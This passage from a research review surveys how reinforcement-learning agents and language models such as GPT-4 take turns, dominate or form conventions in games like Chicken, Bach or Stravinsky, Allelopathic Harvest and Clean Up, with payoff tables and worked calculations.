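They probably do so by carrying habits over from one opponent to another. Suppose agents 1 to 6 rank in that order, and newcomers replace all but 3 and 5. Agents 3 and 5 both yield to the newcomer in position 1, which learns to insist, and both insist against the newcomer in position 6, which learns to yield. If these two newcomers keep their habits when they meet, the old relationship between positions 1 and 6 returns. Agents 3 and 5 also yield to the newcomer in position 2, so it learns to insist too, and chance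 decides whether it or the newcomer in position 1 dominates. If habits always carried over like this, two experienced agents would preserve on average 75% of the old relationships between the newcomers' positions, which is close to the measured figure.

In this experiment, the favoured role goes with an agent's index number, so a newcomer with a high-ranking number dominates others without having won anything itself.

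Rachum and colleagues found similar patterns in data on real animals. In groups of mice, as among the agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the agents most resemble the mice, so the similarity is less surprising.

### One convention for a whole group

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied a conflict that pairs can't settle on their own because it involves a whole group. In their game, Allelopathic Harvest, 24 agents move around a field with 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can also change the colour of unripe berries, or fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 200 steps.

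Berries ripen faster when more of the field is the same colour. Agents would therefore eat the most berries if the whole field were one colour, but they prefer different colours. With two colours and two groups, the game has the same strategic structure as the Battle of the Sexes, except that agents have to learn how to carry out their choices.

In one long training run, 11 agents preferred red berries, and the other 13 were split into three groups preferring blue, green or yellow. At first each group mostly planted its own colour. Later the blue group began to plant red, then the yellow group did too, and red became the most common colour. The agents that preferred red got a reward of 2 for each red berry, and the others got 1. The game is designed so that any shared colour is better for everyone than no convention, so the other 13 also benefited, but the largest group, though not a majority,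 had established a form of dominance.

When the four groups were the same size, none could establish its colour. The agents kept replanting each other's berries, fired at each other more often and ate less. This resembles two players who both insist. Köster and colleagues found several things that could decide the outcome:

- Making one colour brighter than the others was enough for it to win among groups of equal size.
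- A group of 8 could shift the field towards its colour against a group of 16, if its favourite berries were worth far more to it than other berries.
- Agents that began every episode in an all-yellow field left it yellow, even when all 24 preferred red.

In the last case the convention favoured nobody. It survived because a lone agent gains very little by changing the colour of a few plants. Let F(x) be the rate at which berries ripen when they make up a share x of the field. An agent that changes a share m of a uniform field gains t × F(m), where t is the value it places on its own colour relative to the common one, and loses F(1) − F(1 − m). If F(x) = x³ and the agent can change 5% of the field, it would benefit overall only if its own colour was worth over 1,100 times as much to it as the common one. In the experiment, it was worth twice as much.

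Unlike a lone agent, a group could in principle alternate between colours. The colours are evenly mixed again at the start of every episode, so favouring red in one episode and blue in the next would require no extra replanting. But the field looks the same every time, so nothing in it shows whose turn it is.

Köster and colleagues didn't test turn-taking, but one of their experiments shows how hard it would be. They trained 12 networks and randomly drew 24 players from them for each episode, sometimes using the same network more than once. The most popular colour therefore changed from episode to episode. Agents could have done better by working out which colour had the most supporters and planting it, but they failed to learn this. Their conventions shifted only over many episodes, as their networks changed.

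### Turns made of many movements

In a matrix game, a player yields by choosing a single move. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent has to walk to a plant, face it and change its colour, then do the same many more times. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced a way to describe conflicts of this kind. They treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy, the agent's way of choosing moves in every situation, and define a sequential social dilemma in three steps:

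1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival. Classify policies with low values as cooperative and policies with high values as defecting.
2. Let agents with these policies play each other. Their average total rewards give the four payoffs R, S, T and P, as in Chicken, with cooperating in place of yielding and defecting in place of insisting.
3. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some starting situation, R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if either T > R or P > S.

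The condition 2R > T + S rules out games where alternation is the better fair solution. The first version of Chicken in the opening section, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, meets all the conditions, but Chicken Coop fails this one because 2R is 0 and T + S is 3. Researchers who study only sequential social dilemmas will miss many of the conflicts in which turn-taking matters most.

Even so, something like turn-taking can occur in these games. In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, two agents collect apples, and either can remove the other for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. When both agents were aggressive, they typically removed each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples. This resembles the competitive turn-taking of the two trained macaques, since neither agent gives up an advantage it could have kept.

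Turn-taking is also harder to learn when each turn is spread over many movements. As in Zhao's continuous-time games, no rounds mark the end of a turn. The agents see only part of the map, and a rival that walks away from the apples might be yielding or just exploring. An agent also has to learn what to aim for while it is still learning how to move, so if it collides with the other agent while trying to take its turn, the cause may be poor steering rather than a bad plan.

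Rewards for yielding also arrive late. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an agent that steps aside now values the first reward of its next turn at 37% of an immediate one if turns last 100 steps, and at less than 1% if they last 500. Exploration is also less useful than in a matrix game, where one random move can turn a yielding player into an insisting one. A random step on a map rarely changes who gets the apples.

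### Taking turns to clean a river

Few studies have directly measured turn-taking among deep reinforcement learners. The studies of Chicken Coop, Allelopathic Harvest and Gathering measured aggression, berry colours and beam use, but not turn-taking. Papadopoulos and colleagues did measure it, but their deep learners had no memory of earlier episodes. The clearest evidence of turn-taking comes from Clean Up, a game in which the players share a chore.

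In Clean Up, five players earn points by eating apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and eventually stop growing. A player can clean the river but can't eat apples while doing so. Everyone would rather eat while someone else cleans, but if nobody cleans, the apples run out. Ordinary learning agents usually fail in this game because each tries only to get apples for itself.

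Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, gave agents a concern for their reputation by adding a second term to the reward:

reward = apples − α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it).

An agent loses about 2.7 (α) per step for each unit its cleaning level is below the group average, but only about 0.18 (β) for each unit above it. The value of past cleaning halves about every 23 steps. If one agent has a cleaning level of 10 and the other four have 0, the average is 2, so each of the four loses about 5.4 per step and the agent that cleaned loses about 1.4.

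Hughes and colleagues compared two conditions. In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the human players looked alike to each other and saw only their own cleaning level, while the agents received very noisy information about the others' levels. The 120 human players played seven episodes in each condition, in groups of five.

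To measure turn-taking, Hughes and colleagues recorded the order in which players entered the river. They gave each entry a value based on how many other entries had come since that player's last one. The value is 1 for none, 0.75 for one, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four or more. The turn-taking score is 1 minus the average of these values, so it is 0 if one player makes every entry and 1 if all five rotate strictly.

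The agents' average score was 0.75 when they were identifiable and 0.56 when they were anonymous. If each of the five players were equally likely to make each entry, the long-run score would be 0.59, so only the identifiable agents rotated more than chance would explain.

People also took turns significantly more when they were identifiable. One human group had a low score of 0.30, and another had a high score of 0.78. The table shows averages per episode. The agents' episodes were half as long and used different settings, so their totals aren't comparable with people's.

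| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned by the group | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Territoriality in the river | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Territoriality is 0 if all players use the same parts of the river and 1 if no two players share any. Dividing the river into five stretches was another fair way to share the work, but both people and agents relied on it less when they were identifiable. Groups that took turns more often also earned more.

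Hughes and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to learn than territories because the game provides a cue for when to switch. A player in the orchard can see someone leave the river, which means fewer apples will soon grow unless another player goes to clean. Agents that start by moving at random often experience this sequence, but they are very unlikely to stay in five separate territories by chance. A cue for when to switch also helped the people in Zhao's games.

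The agents' reward may also explain part of the result. It penalises falling behind in recent cleaning, so the agents that haven't cleaned lately have the strongest reason to go next. This gives them a reason to share the work equally, which independent learners normally lack, but it doesn't make rotation inevitable, since all five could meet the same standard by cleaning at the same time. The agents also had networks with memory, and they trained in groups drawn at random from a population of 120. A rule about who had cleaned least would work in any of these groups, so it would have been more useful than a habit tied to one partner.

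What made people take turns is less clear. In the identifiable condition, they could recognise each other and see a running record of everyone's cleaning, and either could have helped. In a questionnaire, 94% of participants said they had paid attention to this record. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) had already reported the same measurements, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

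Clean Up may also favour rotation because it gives every player the same tools and rewards. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* uses learning models to study the volunteer's dilemma, in which one member of a group has to accept a loss for everyone to benefit. In experiments with people, groups take turns volunteering when every member would lose the same amount, but a different convention forms when one member would lose less than the others.

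## Trained agents meeting partners they did not train with

Two agents can follow a convention perfectly with each other and still fail with a new partner. Suppose several pairs learn the Battle of the Exes separately, and in each pair one agent learns to insist in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. If two odd-round agents from different pairs meet, they collide in every odd round, both yield in every even round, and earn nothing all game. Dominance carries over no better, because two agents that each dominated an old partner will both keep insisting. If chance decided each agent's role in training, about half of the new pairs would coordinate in every round and half in none, under either convention.

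Researchers distinguish self-play, which tests agents with the partners they trained with, from cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately. An agent can do better with strangers by working out what a new partner is doing and adapting to it. But an agent that always gives way to a stubborn partner is fully compatible with it and never gets its own preferred outcome, so a test of compatibility does not necessarily measure fairness.

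### Bach or Stravinsky on a map

Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 simulated environments for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the current version. Researchers can train their agents in an environment for as long as they like, but not with the partners used in the test. Those partners are bots that Agapiou and colleagues trained to behave in particular ways. The tested agents don't learn during a test, so they can adapt only by using their memory of the current episode.

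In the two-player version of Bach or Stravinsky, the agents walk around a map and collect two kinds of resource, one for each composer. Each starts with one of both kinds. When either agent fires a beam at the other, the program works out their payoffs from what they are carrying. The share of an agent's resources that are Bach counts as its probability of choosing Bach, so an agent that has picked up five Bach resources chooses Bach with probability 6/7. The underlying payoffs, with the Bach fan's first, are:

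| | Stravinsky fan: Bach | Stravinsky fan: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach fan: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The fans' roles are fixed, and each agent trains and plays in only one of them. If the Bach fan's share of Bach is b and the Stravinsky fan's is c, the program pays them the average result of these probabilities:

Bach fan: 3bc + 2(1 − b)(1 − c)

Stravinsky fan: 2bc + 3(1 − b)(1 − c).

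| What the agents have collected | Bach fan | Stravinsky fan |
|---|---|---|
| Five Bach each | 2.24 | 1.53 |
| Five Stravinsky each | 1.53 | 2.24 |
| Five of their own favourite each | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Equal amounts of both | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Agents could earn as much as each other by always carrying equal amounts of both resources, but they would get only 1.25 per meeting. If they alternated between the first two rows, they would average 1.89. As in the ordinary game, they have to take turns from one meeting to the next to share the better outcome without waste.

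After each meeting, the program resets what both agents carry and removes them from the map for five steps. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps, and trained agents usually meet more than 50 times per episode. An agent can't see what its partner is carrying, but if the two are close enough, it can watch the partner pick things up and change its own choice before they meet, as players could in Hawkins and Goldstone's real-time game.

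### Eight partners

Agapiou and colleagues test agents with eight kinds of partner in this game. The table shows the average payoffs per meeting, with the tested agent's first. These averages hold if the agent gives the best reply, both players commit fully to their choices, and the copying partners make no mistakes.

| Test | Agent prefers | What the partner does | Best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
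| 0 | Stravinsky | Always picks Bach, its own favourite | Yield | 2, 3 |
| 1 | Bach | Always picks Bach, though it prefers Stravinsky | Insist | 3, 2 |
| 2 | Stravinsky | Always picks Stravinsky, though it prefers Bach | Insist | 3, 2 |
| 3 | Bach | Always picks Stravinsky, its own favourite | Yield | 2, 3 |
| 4 | Bach | Imperfectly copies the agent's last choice | Insist | 3, 2 |
| 5 | Stravinsky | Imperfectly copies the agent's last choice | Insist | 3, 2 |
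| 6 | Bach | Switches after every meeting | Take turns | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 7 | Bach | Switches after every three meetings | Take turns in threes | 2.5, 2.5 |

People sometimes hold out against a stubborn partner in the hope of getting a turn, but the bots in tests 0 and 3 never yield, so every meeting in which the agent holds out is wasted. The bots in tests 1 and 2 never change their choice either, but they choose the option the agent prefers.

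When the partner copies the agent's previous choice, the agent decides who gets the better outcome. If the agent tried to share by alternating after every meeting, the two would never match, because the partner is always one choice behind. If it switched every five meetings, only the first meeting of each turn would fail and both players would average 2, but the agent earns 3 by always choosing the option it prefers.

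In the last two tests, the partner takes turns whatever the agent does. An agent that expected its partner to repeat its last choice would always be wrong in test 6 but right two times out of three in test 7, while one that expected a switch after every meeting would always be right in test 6 but right only a third of the time in test 7. To do well in both, an agent has to work out how long the turns last or watch what the partner is collecting.

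### What a high score means

The main score is the tested agents' average reward, excluding their partners' rewards. Agapiou and colleagues rescale it so that 0 usually corresponds to an agent that moves at random, and 1 to an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on that test to maximise its own reward. An agent therefore gets a high score by doing what is best for itself with a given partner.

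Yielding every time to a stubborn partner therefore counts as a complete success, even though it produces a dominance convention with a fairness ratio of 0. The best reply leads to dominance in six of the eight tests, with the agent dominated in two and dominant in four. It leads to turn-taking only in tests 6 and 7, where the partner imposes that pattern. An agent that could only match its partner's choice would get a full score with the stubborn, compliant and turn-taking partners. To get a full score with the copying partners, it would also have to keep choosing its own favourite.

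An agent committed to equal turns would score badly. If it alternated with a stubborn partner, they would coordinate in half of their meetings, and the agent would average 1 instead of 2. With a copying partner, any attempt to share would lower the agent's score. This doesn't invalidate the tests, because recognising what a partner is doing is a useful skill. But a high score doesn't show that an agent would share the better outcome when it had the choice.

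Agapiou and colleagues suggest secondary measures for this purpose, such as the partners' rewards and how equally the partners share them. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues calculated both in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the first version of Melting Pot. Their equality measure compares the test partners only with each other. A two-player game has only one test partner, so the measure equals 1 whenever that partner earns anything, even if the agent dominates it. Measuring fairness between the two players would require comparing the agent's reward with the partner's.

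### How the algorithms scored

Agapiou and colleagues tested two general-purpose algorithms, ACB (a standard actor-critic method) and V-MPO, and a third, OPRE, designed for games with several agents. Every agent had a network with memory and trained for a billion steps. ACB scored highest on average across the whole collection, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. In the 2021 version, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C, an earlier form of ACB, last. They think ACB improved on A3C mainly because they added a component that adjusts for the different sizes of rewards in different games. They warn that the ranking isn't definitive because they didn't tune the algorithms carefully. For Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken, they plot a separate learning curve for each test.

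In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm in two ways, once to maximise the agent's own reward and once to maximise the group's. In Bach or Stravinsky, A3C and OPRE agents trained on the group's reward did about as well in self-play as those trained on their own reward, but the group-reward agents scored closer to random play with test partners they had not trained with.

The table shows average rewards in an eight-player version of Chicken. The first three columns cover tests with unfamiliar partners. In the last column, every player was a copy of the same agent.

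| Agent | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward | 11.9 | 14.1 | 30.1 | 14.8 |
| A3C, group's reward | 11.1 | 7.7 | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| OPRE, own reward | 10.9 | 13.2 | 26.2 | 14.6 |
| OPRE, group's reward | 11.2 | 7.0 | 15.6 | 21.7 |
| V-MPO, own reward | 8.4 | 13.9 | 24.6 | 11.5 |
| V-MPO, group's reward | 10.8 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 21.5 |
| Exploiter | 14.1 | 14.3 | 36.4 | – |

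Agents trained on the group's reward did best when everyone else behaved the same way. In tests 3 and 4, they earned only about half to three quarters as much as agents trained on their own reward. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents learn only to cooperate, so other players can exploit them. In Chicken, the test partners earned far more with these agents, but the rewards were spread slightly less equally among the partners, probably because not all of them found a cooperative agent to exploit.

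In the 2021 version, whoever earned less in a meeting usually left the map for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so a player who yielded also lost the chance to meet others. The current version removes both players for the same length of time.

### Partners that respond in Chicken

In Melting Pot's Chicken, an agent gets 5 for insisting while its partner yields, 3 when both yield, 2 for yielding while its partner insists and 0 when both insist. Taking turns is a better fair solution than both yielding, because it gives each agent an average of 3.5.

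The two-player version has ten tests. Some use bots with fixed habits, as in Bach or Stravinsky. Against a bot that always yields, the agent scores highest by insisting, which gives it 5 and the bot 2, although both could have had 3. Other bots respond to what the agent does. In four tests, the bot plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move, and the agent's best reply is to alternate with it. If the agent insists while the bot yields, the bot will insist next time. The agent should then yield, after which the bot will yield again.

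A partner that copies the agent's last choice leads to different conventions in the two games because the players have to match in Bach or Stravinsky and differ in Chicken. In Bach or Stravinsky, the copier lets the agent dominate. In Chicken, the copier insists right after the agent does, so the agent can't keep winning.

Other bots yield until the agent has insisted once or twice, then insist for the rest of the episode. At first, they look the same as tit-for-tat bots. Suppose an agent expects 50 meetings and doesn't know whether its partner plays tit-for-tat or will insist forever after a single provocation. If both keep yielding, the agent scores 150. If it insists in the first meeting and then plays its best reply, it scores 175 against the tit-for-tat bot but only 103 against the unforgiving one. Insisting first is worth the risk only if the chance of a tit-for-tat partner is above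 about 65%. So an agent that sticks with mutual yielding may be acting sensibly, even though taking turns would score higher with some partners.

In two of the four turn-taking tests, the bot insists at first and switches to tit-for-tat only if the agent insists too. The agent loses 2 points by insisting in that meeting, but it then averages 3.5 points per meeting instead of 2 and recovers the loss within two meetings. Holding out can therefore turn dominance into alternation with this bot, but not with the stubborn partners in Bach or Stravinsky. Against another Chicken bot, which always insists, holding out only loses points.

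### Two agents that both try to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues trained both agents separately to cooperate, unlike Melting Pot, whose bots follow set rules. They imagine two companies that each train a negotiating system and deploy it without first agreeing on how the systems should share the gains. Their main game is the unequal Bach or Stravinsky from the section on equilibrium theory, which pays (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky.

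One of their methods extends an algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a welfare function, and the agent learns a policy for each player that together maximise it.
2. The agent also learns a punishment policy, which keeps the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy and checks whether the partner has gained by departing from theirs. If so, it punishes the partner for a while.

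Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions. The first is the sum of the payoffs, which favours always choosing Bach. The second subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent earnings, and with a large enough penalty it favours always choosing Stravinsky. Neither singles out alternation. Replacing a round of Bach with one of Stravinsky lowers the total by 1 and the gap by 3 each time, so if one replacement improves welfare, the next does too.

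If the first player's agent maximises the sum and the second player's agent also penalises inequality, they never coordinate. The tit-for-tat rule doesn't help, because the second player gets 0 by departing from the Bach policy and would have got 1 by following it. Since the second player hasn't gained, the first player's agent detects no defection and continues as before.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

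Their other method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), uses no explicit welfare function. An ordinary learner changes its strategy in whichever direction would raise its own payoff if the partner stayed the same. LOLA also takes into account how its change will affect the partner's next learning step. If each strategy is a single number, θ₁ or θ₂, and the players' expected payoffs are V₁ and V₂, the first player's update is

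change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary one. The last factor measures how a change in the agent's strategy alters the direction in which the partner learns, and the factor before it measures how much the partner's change affects the agent. δ and η are the sizes of the two players' learning steps.

Suppose, with the payoffs above, that the first player chooses Bach with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. The first player expects 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from Bach and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 from Stravinsky. The ordinary term is therefore 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and an ordinary learner would start choosing Bach less often. But if the first player chooses Bach more often, the second player has more reason to learn to choose it too. With η = 0.1, this adds 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3, which brings the total to +0.1, so a LOLA learner chooses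 Bach more often. If the second player also uses LOLA, its own term changes from −0.5 to −1.16 by the same calculation, which pushes it harder towards Stravinsky.

Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA agents that could respond to both players' moves in the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents from different training runs all cooperated with each other. In Bach or Stravinsky, every run produced a pair that coordinated in self-play, but different runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate with each other.

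The two methods fail for different reasons. The tit-for-tat agents disagree because their designers chose different principles. Nobody chose a principle for the LOLA agents. Stastny and colleagues classified each pair afterwards by the welfare function its outcome happened to maximise. They note that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric game, where every impartial principle recommends the same solution. Agreeing on what is fair therefore helps only if the training method makes agents act on that agreement.

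Across Stastny and colleagues' experiments, cross-play between agents with the same welfare function was slightly worse than self-play in the unequal games, and cross-play between agents with different welfare functions was much worse. The self-play results may slightly overstate performance, because the researchers discarded some agents that were trained to maximise the sum but learned the equal outcome instead.

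### Changing norms to match a partner

Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. They call such an agent norm-adaptive. It starts with one function from the set and draws again if the partner seems to be following a different acceptable function. It punishes only behaviour that none of its acceptable functions can explain.

Two flexible agents may stay mismatched briefly if both change functions at once. If both choose between two functions at random and notice a mismatch after one round, they have a one in two chance of matching at each attempt, so agents that start with different functions lose two rounds on average. In the experiments, coordination in Bach or Stravinsky failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

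This coordinates the agents quickly, but it doesn't produce turn-taking. Once they agree on Bach or Stravinsky, they stay with it, and which player is favoured from then on depends on chance.

Stastny and colleagues also tested the method in a game where two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it gives one of them a larger reward than the other. Each agent can also collect "disagreement coins" of its own colour by itself. Always collecting cooperation coins gives the largest combined reward, but an agent that cares about equality would let the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin now and then.

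The table shows how close pairs came to the best possible result. Each score uses whichever of the two welfare functions gives the higher value, so favouring one principle over the other does not lower a pair's score.

| One player's agent accepts | Other accepts only the sum | Other accepts only the equality-weighing function | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
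| Only the equality-weighing function | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two principles clash badly in one arrangement (0.12) but hardly at all when the players swap them (0.92). This is probably because, when the disadvantaged player takes coins to even out the payoffs, an advantaged partner that cares only about the total may treat this as defection and punish it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing fair-minded behaviour in this game. With the principles swapped, the advantaged player would tolerate its partner taking some extra coins, but the partner doesn't take them. Neither mismatch is harmless in Bach or Stravinsky, because even if each agent follows the principle that favours its partner, they choose different composers and get nothing.

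### Why flexibility can be exploited

A flexible agent will adopt its partner's principle if the partner refuses to change. Suppose the first player's designer can build an agent that always chooses Bach or one that accepts both outcomes, and the second player's designer can build one that always chooses Stravinsky or one that accepts both. Ignoring the few rounds it takes to settle, and assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to end up at either outcome, the average payoffs are:

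| | Second agent: flexible | Second agent: only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent: only Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Norm-adaptive agents solve the coordination problem within the game, but their designers face a game of Chicken beforehand, when they choose whether to make their agents flexible. Each designer would prefer to build an inflexible agent if the other builds a flexible one, but both do worst if neither agent can adapt.

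Stastny and colleagues argue that neither player is worse off if one switches to a flexible agent that still accepts its original principle. In the table, this holds when the partner is inflexible. But when the partner is already flexible, switching lowers the first player's average from 4 to 3. A designer who expects others to build flexible agents therefore has a reason not to build one.

Stastny and colleagues show that no design can remove this trade-off entirely. Their argument concerns two agents that can't be exploited, in the sense that each one's strategy is part of an equilibrium under its own principle. The first agent can't average more than 2 against the second agent's Stravinsky strategy. If it could, it would have a reason to abandon Stravinsky when both were supposed to choose it, and the Stravinsky convention would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second agent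 can't average more than 1 against the first agent's Bach strategy. The pair can therefore earn at most 2 and 1, less in total than under either convention. To do better, at least one agent has to give its partner some opportunity to exploit it.

Real negotiations would be even harder, because the agents in these experiments knew each other's rewards and their designers supplied the list of acceptable principles. If rewards were private, a player might misreport them to make its preferred outcome look fairer.

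### Why shared-reward methods don't settle who is favoured

Research on zero-shot coordination studies how separately trained agents can work together at their first meeting. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) credits the idea to Hu and colleagues (2020). In the usual setting it describes, designers agree on a learning rule, apply it independently without sharing details such as random seeds, and then test their agents together.

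Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. During training, it randomly swaps options that are equivalent in the game, so an agent can't learn a habit that works only if its partner has learned the same one. Suppose two agents each earn 10 if they choose the same one of two identical doors, or 9 if both choose a third door painted red. Agents that train together may learn to use the left door, but they earn nothing with a stranger who learned to use the right one. Other-Play leads them to the red door, which both can identify without agreeing beforehand.

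Other-Play works because both agents have the same goal. Zero-shot coordination is usually defined for players who share a single reward, and a pair's cross-play score is that reward. To apply the method to Bach or Stravinsky, a designer would have to combine the two players' payoffs into one number. If Bach gives the players (4, 1) and Stravinsky gives them (2, 2), adding the payoffs favours Bach and taking the smaller one favours Stravinsky, so the designer's choice between these methods decides which player gets their preferred outcome. If two designers made different choices, their agents would earn nothing together, even if both designers used Other-Play flawlessly.

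In the symmetric game, turn-taking and dominance give the two players the same total payoff, so an agent trained to maximize that total gets the same reward whether it or its partner always gets the smaller share.

Newer methods mostly improve how agents coordinate while still assuming that the players share one reward. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides existing approaches into those that avoid arbitrary conventions, as Other-Play does, and those that train an agent with a varied population of partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across varied environments. These agents learned more general habits and worked better with people than agents from competing methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026)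 adds a stricter test in which agents meet partners trained by different methods, but the players still share one reward.

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found that encouraging agents to look at the same prominent objects in their surroundings improves coordination with unknown partners. A similar cue might help two strangers take turns, since people in Zhao's continuous-time games alternated better when they had a shared signal for when to swap. But strangers could just as easily use a shared cue to agree on the same winner every time.

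How often agents succeed in a repeated game can depend on which equilibrium counts as success. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reports an experiment in which reasoning agents played a repeated Battle of the Sexes and had to discover the payoffs. Agents using any of three methods always ended up playing some one-shot equilibrium, but they followed the particular cooperative pattern described in their prompt 0%, 0% and 78.6% of the time under the three methods.

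## Language models in the repeated Battle of the Sexes

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. To make one play a repeated game, researchers write a prompt that contains the rules, a record of the earlier rounds and a request for the next move. After each round, they add both players' moves and scores to the record and send the updated prompt. The model is not trained further during the game, so it can adapt to a partner only by using the record.

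Taking turns should be easier for language models than for most of the learners in earlier sections. A language model gets the whole history of play, while many of those learners had no memory of who won the previous round. The plan of alternating, which Arifovic and Ledyard had to give some of their agents in advance, has probably also appeared in the model's training text. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) asked four language models about classic games and found that the models could describe the rules, the best strategies and the ways people play. But a model that can describe a strategy may still not use it when it plays.

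### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would join a partner that was already taking turns. They focused on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Their 2023 preprint of the same title covered only GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models. The journal version added Claude 2, Llama 2 and an experiment with people.

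The payoffs, with GPT-4's first, were:

| | Partner: football | Partner: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **GPT-4: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The conflict is mild, since the player who yields still gets 70% of what the other gets. Akata and colleagues labeled the options F and J so that the names would not suggest a choice. The players knew that each game would last ten rounds. The model had to answer immediately with one letter, and the researchers set its "temperature" to 0 so that it always gave its most likely answer.

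Every model played every other model and three scripted partners. Two of the scripted partners each stuck to one option throughout. The third alternated, starting with the option GPT-4 preferred, so the odd rounds were GPT-4's turn and the even rounds were the partner's. GPT-4 did well against the partners that never switched, but it chose football in all ten rounds against the alternating one. The table compares always choosing football with other ways of playing against the alternating partner.

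| Response to the alternating partner | Rounds coordinated | Rounds insisting | Own points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insist every time (GPT-4) | 5 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Take turns in step | 10 | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| Yield every time | 5 | 0 | 35 | 50 |
| Toss a coin (average) | 5 | 5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Insist once, then copy the partner's last choice | 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

GPT-4 and its partner coordinated no more often than they would have by chance, and GPT-4 got its preferred outcome every time they did. The pair therefore had a fairness ratio of 0, as under dominance, but an efficiency of only 0.5.

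An agent using fictitious play ignores the order of its partner's moves. It would settle into the same behaviour because, with these payoffs, it yields only if its partner has insisted on its own preferred option in more than 59% of past rounds.

Akata and colleagues varied the prompt to check whether its wording explained GPT-4's failure to alternate. They changed the order of the options, replaced F and J with other letters, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 coordinated in exactly half of the rounds under every combination. It also failed to alternate when the prompt described a cooking competition or a collaborative project. When they gradually changed the payoffs until GPT-4 earned more from the other option, it switched to choosing that option every time, so its choices depended on the payoffs and not on a bias toward one letter.

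These checks matter more than usual because a model at temperature 0 plays nearly the same game each time it gets the same prompt. Repeating a game would add little evidence, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many different prompts produced the result.

Akata and colleagues chose the Battle of the Sexes after a tournament of 144 two-player games. GPT-4 earned 99% of its maximum in games where one outcome is clearly best for both players, 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family and 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. The maximum is what a player would earn if both players always acted in that player's interest. A player who alternates perfectly between payoffs of 10 and 7 therefore scores only 85%, while one who dominates and always gets 10 scores 100%. This makes the 80% score weak evidence of how well GPT-4 shared, and the games against the scripted partner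 are much stronger evidence.

### Asking for a prediction first

To test whether GPT-4 kept choosing football because it had not detected that its partner was alternating, Akata and colleagues asked it during the game to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same game as one between two other players, it predicted the alternating player's moves correctly from round 3. But when they asked it only for a move, it still chose football in rounds 6, 8 and 10, when the partner chose ballet.

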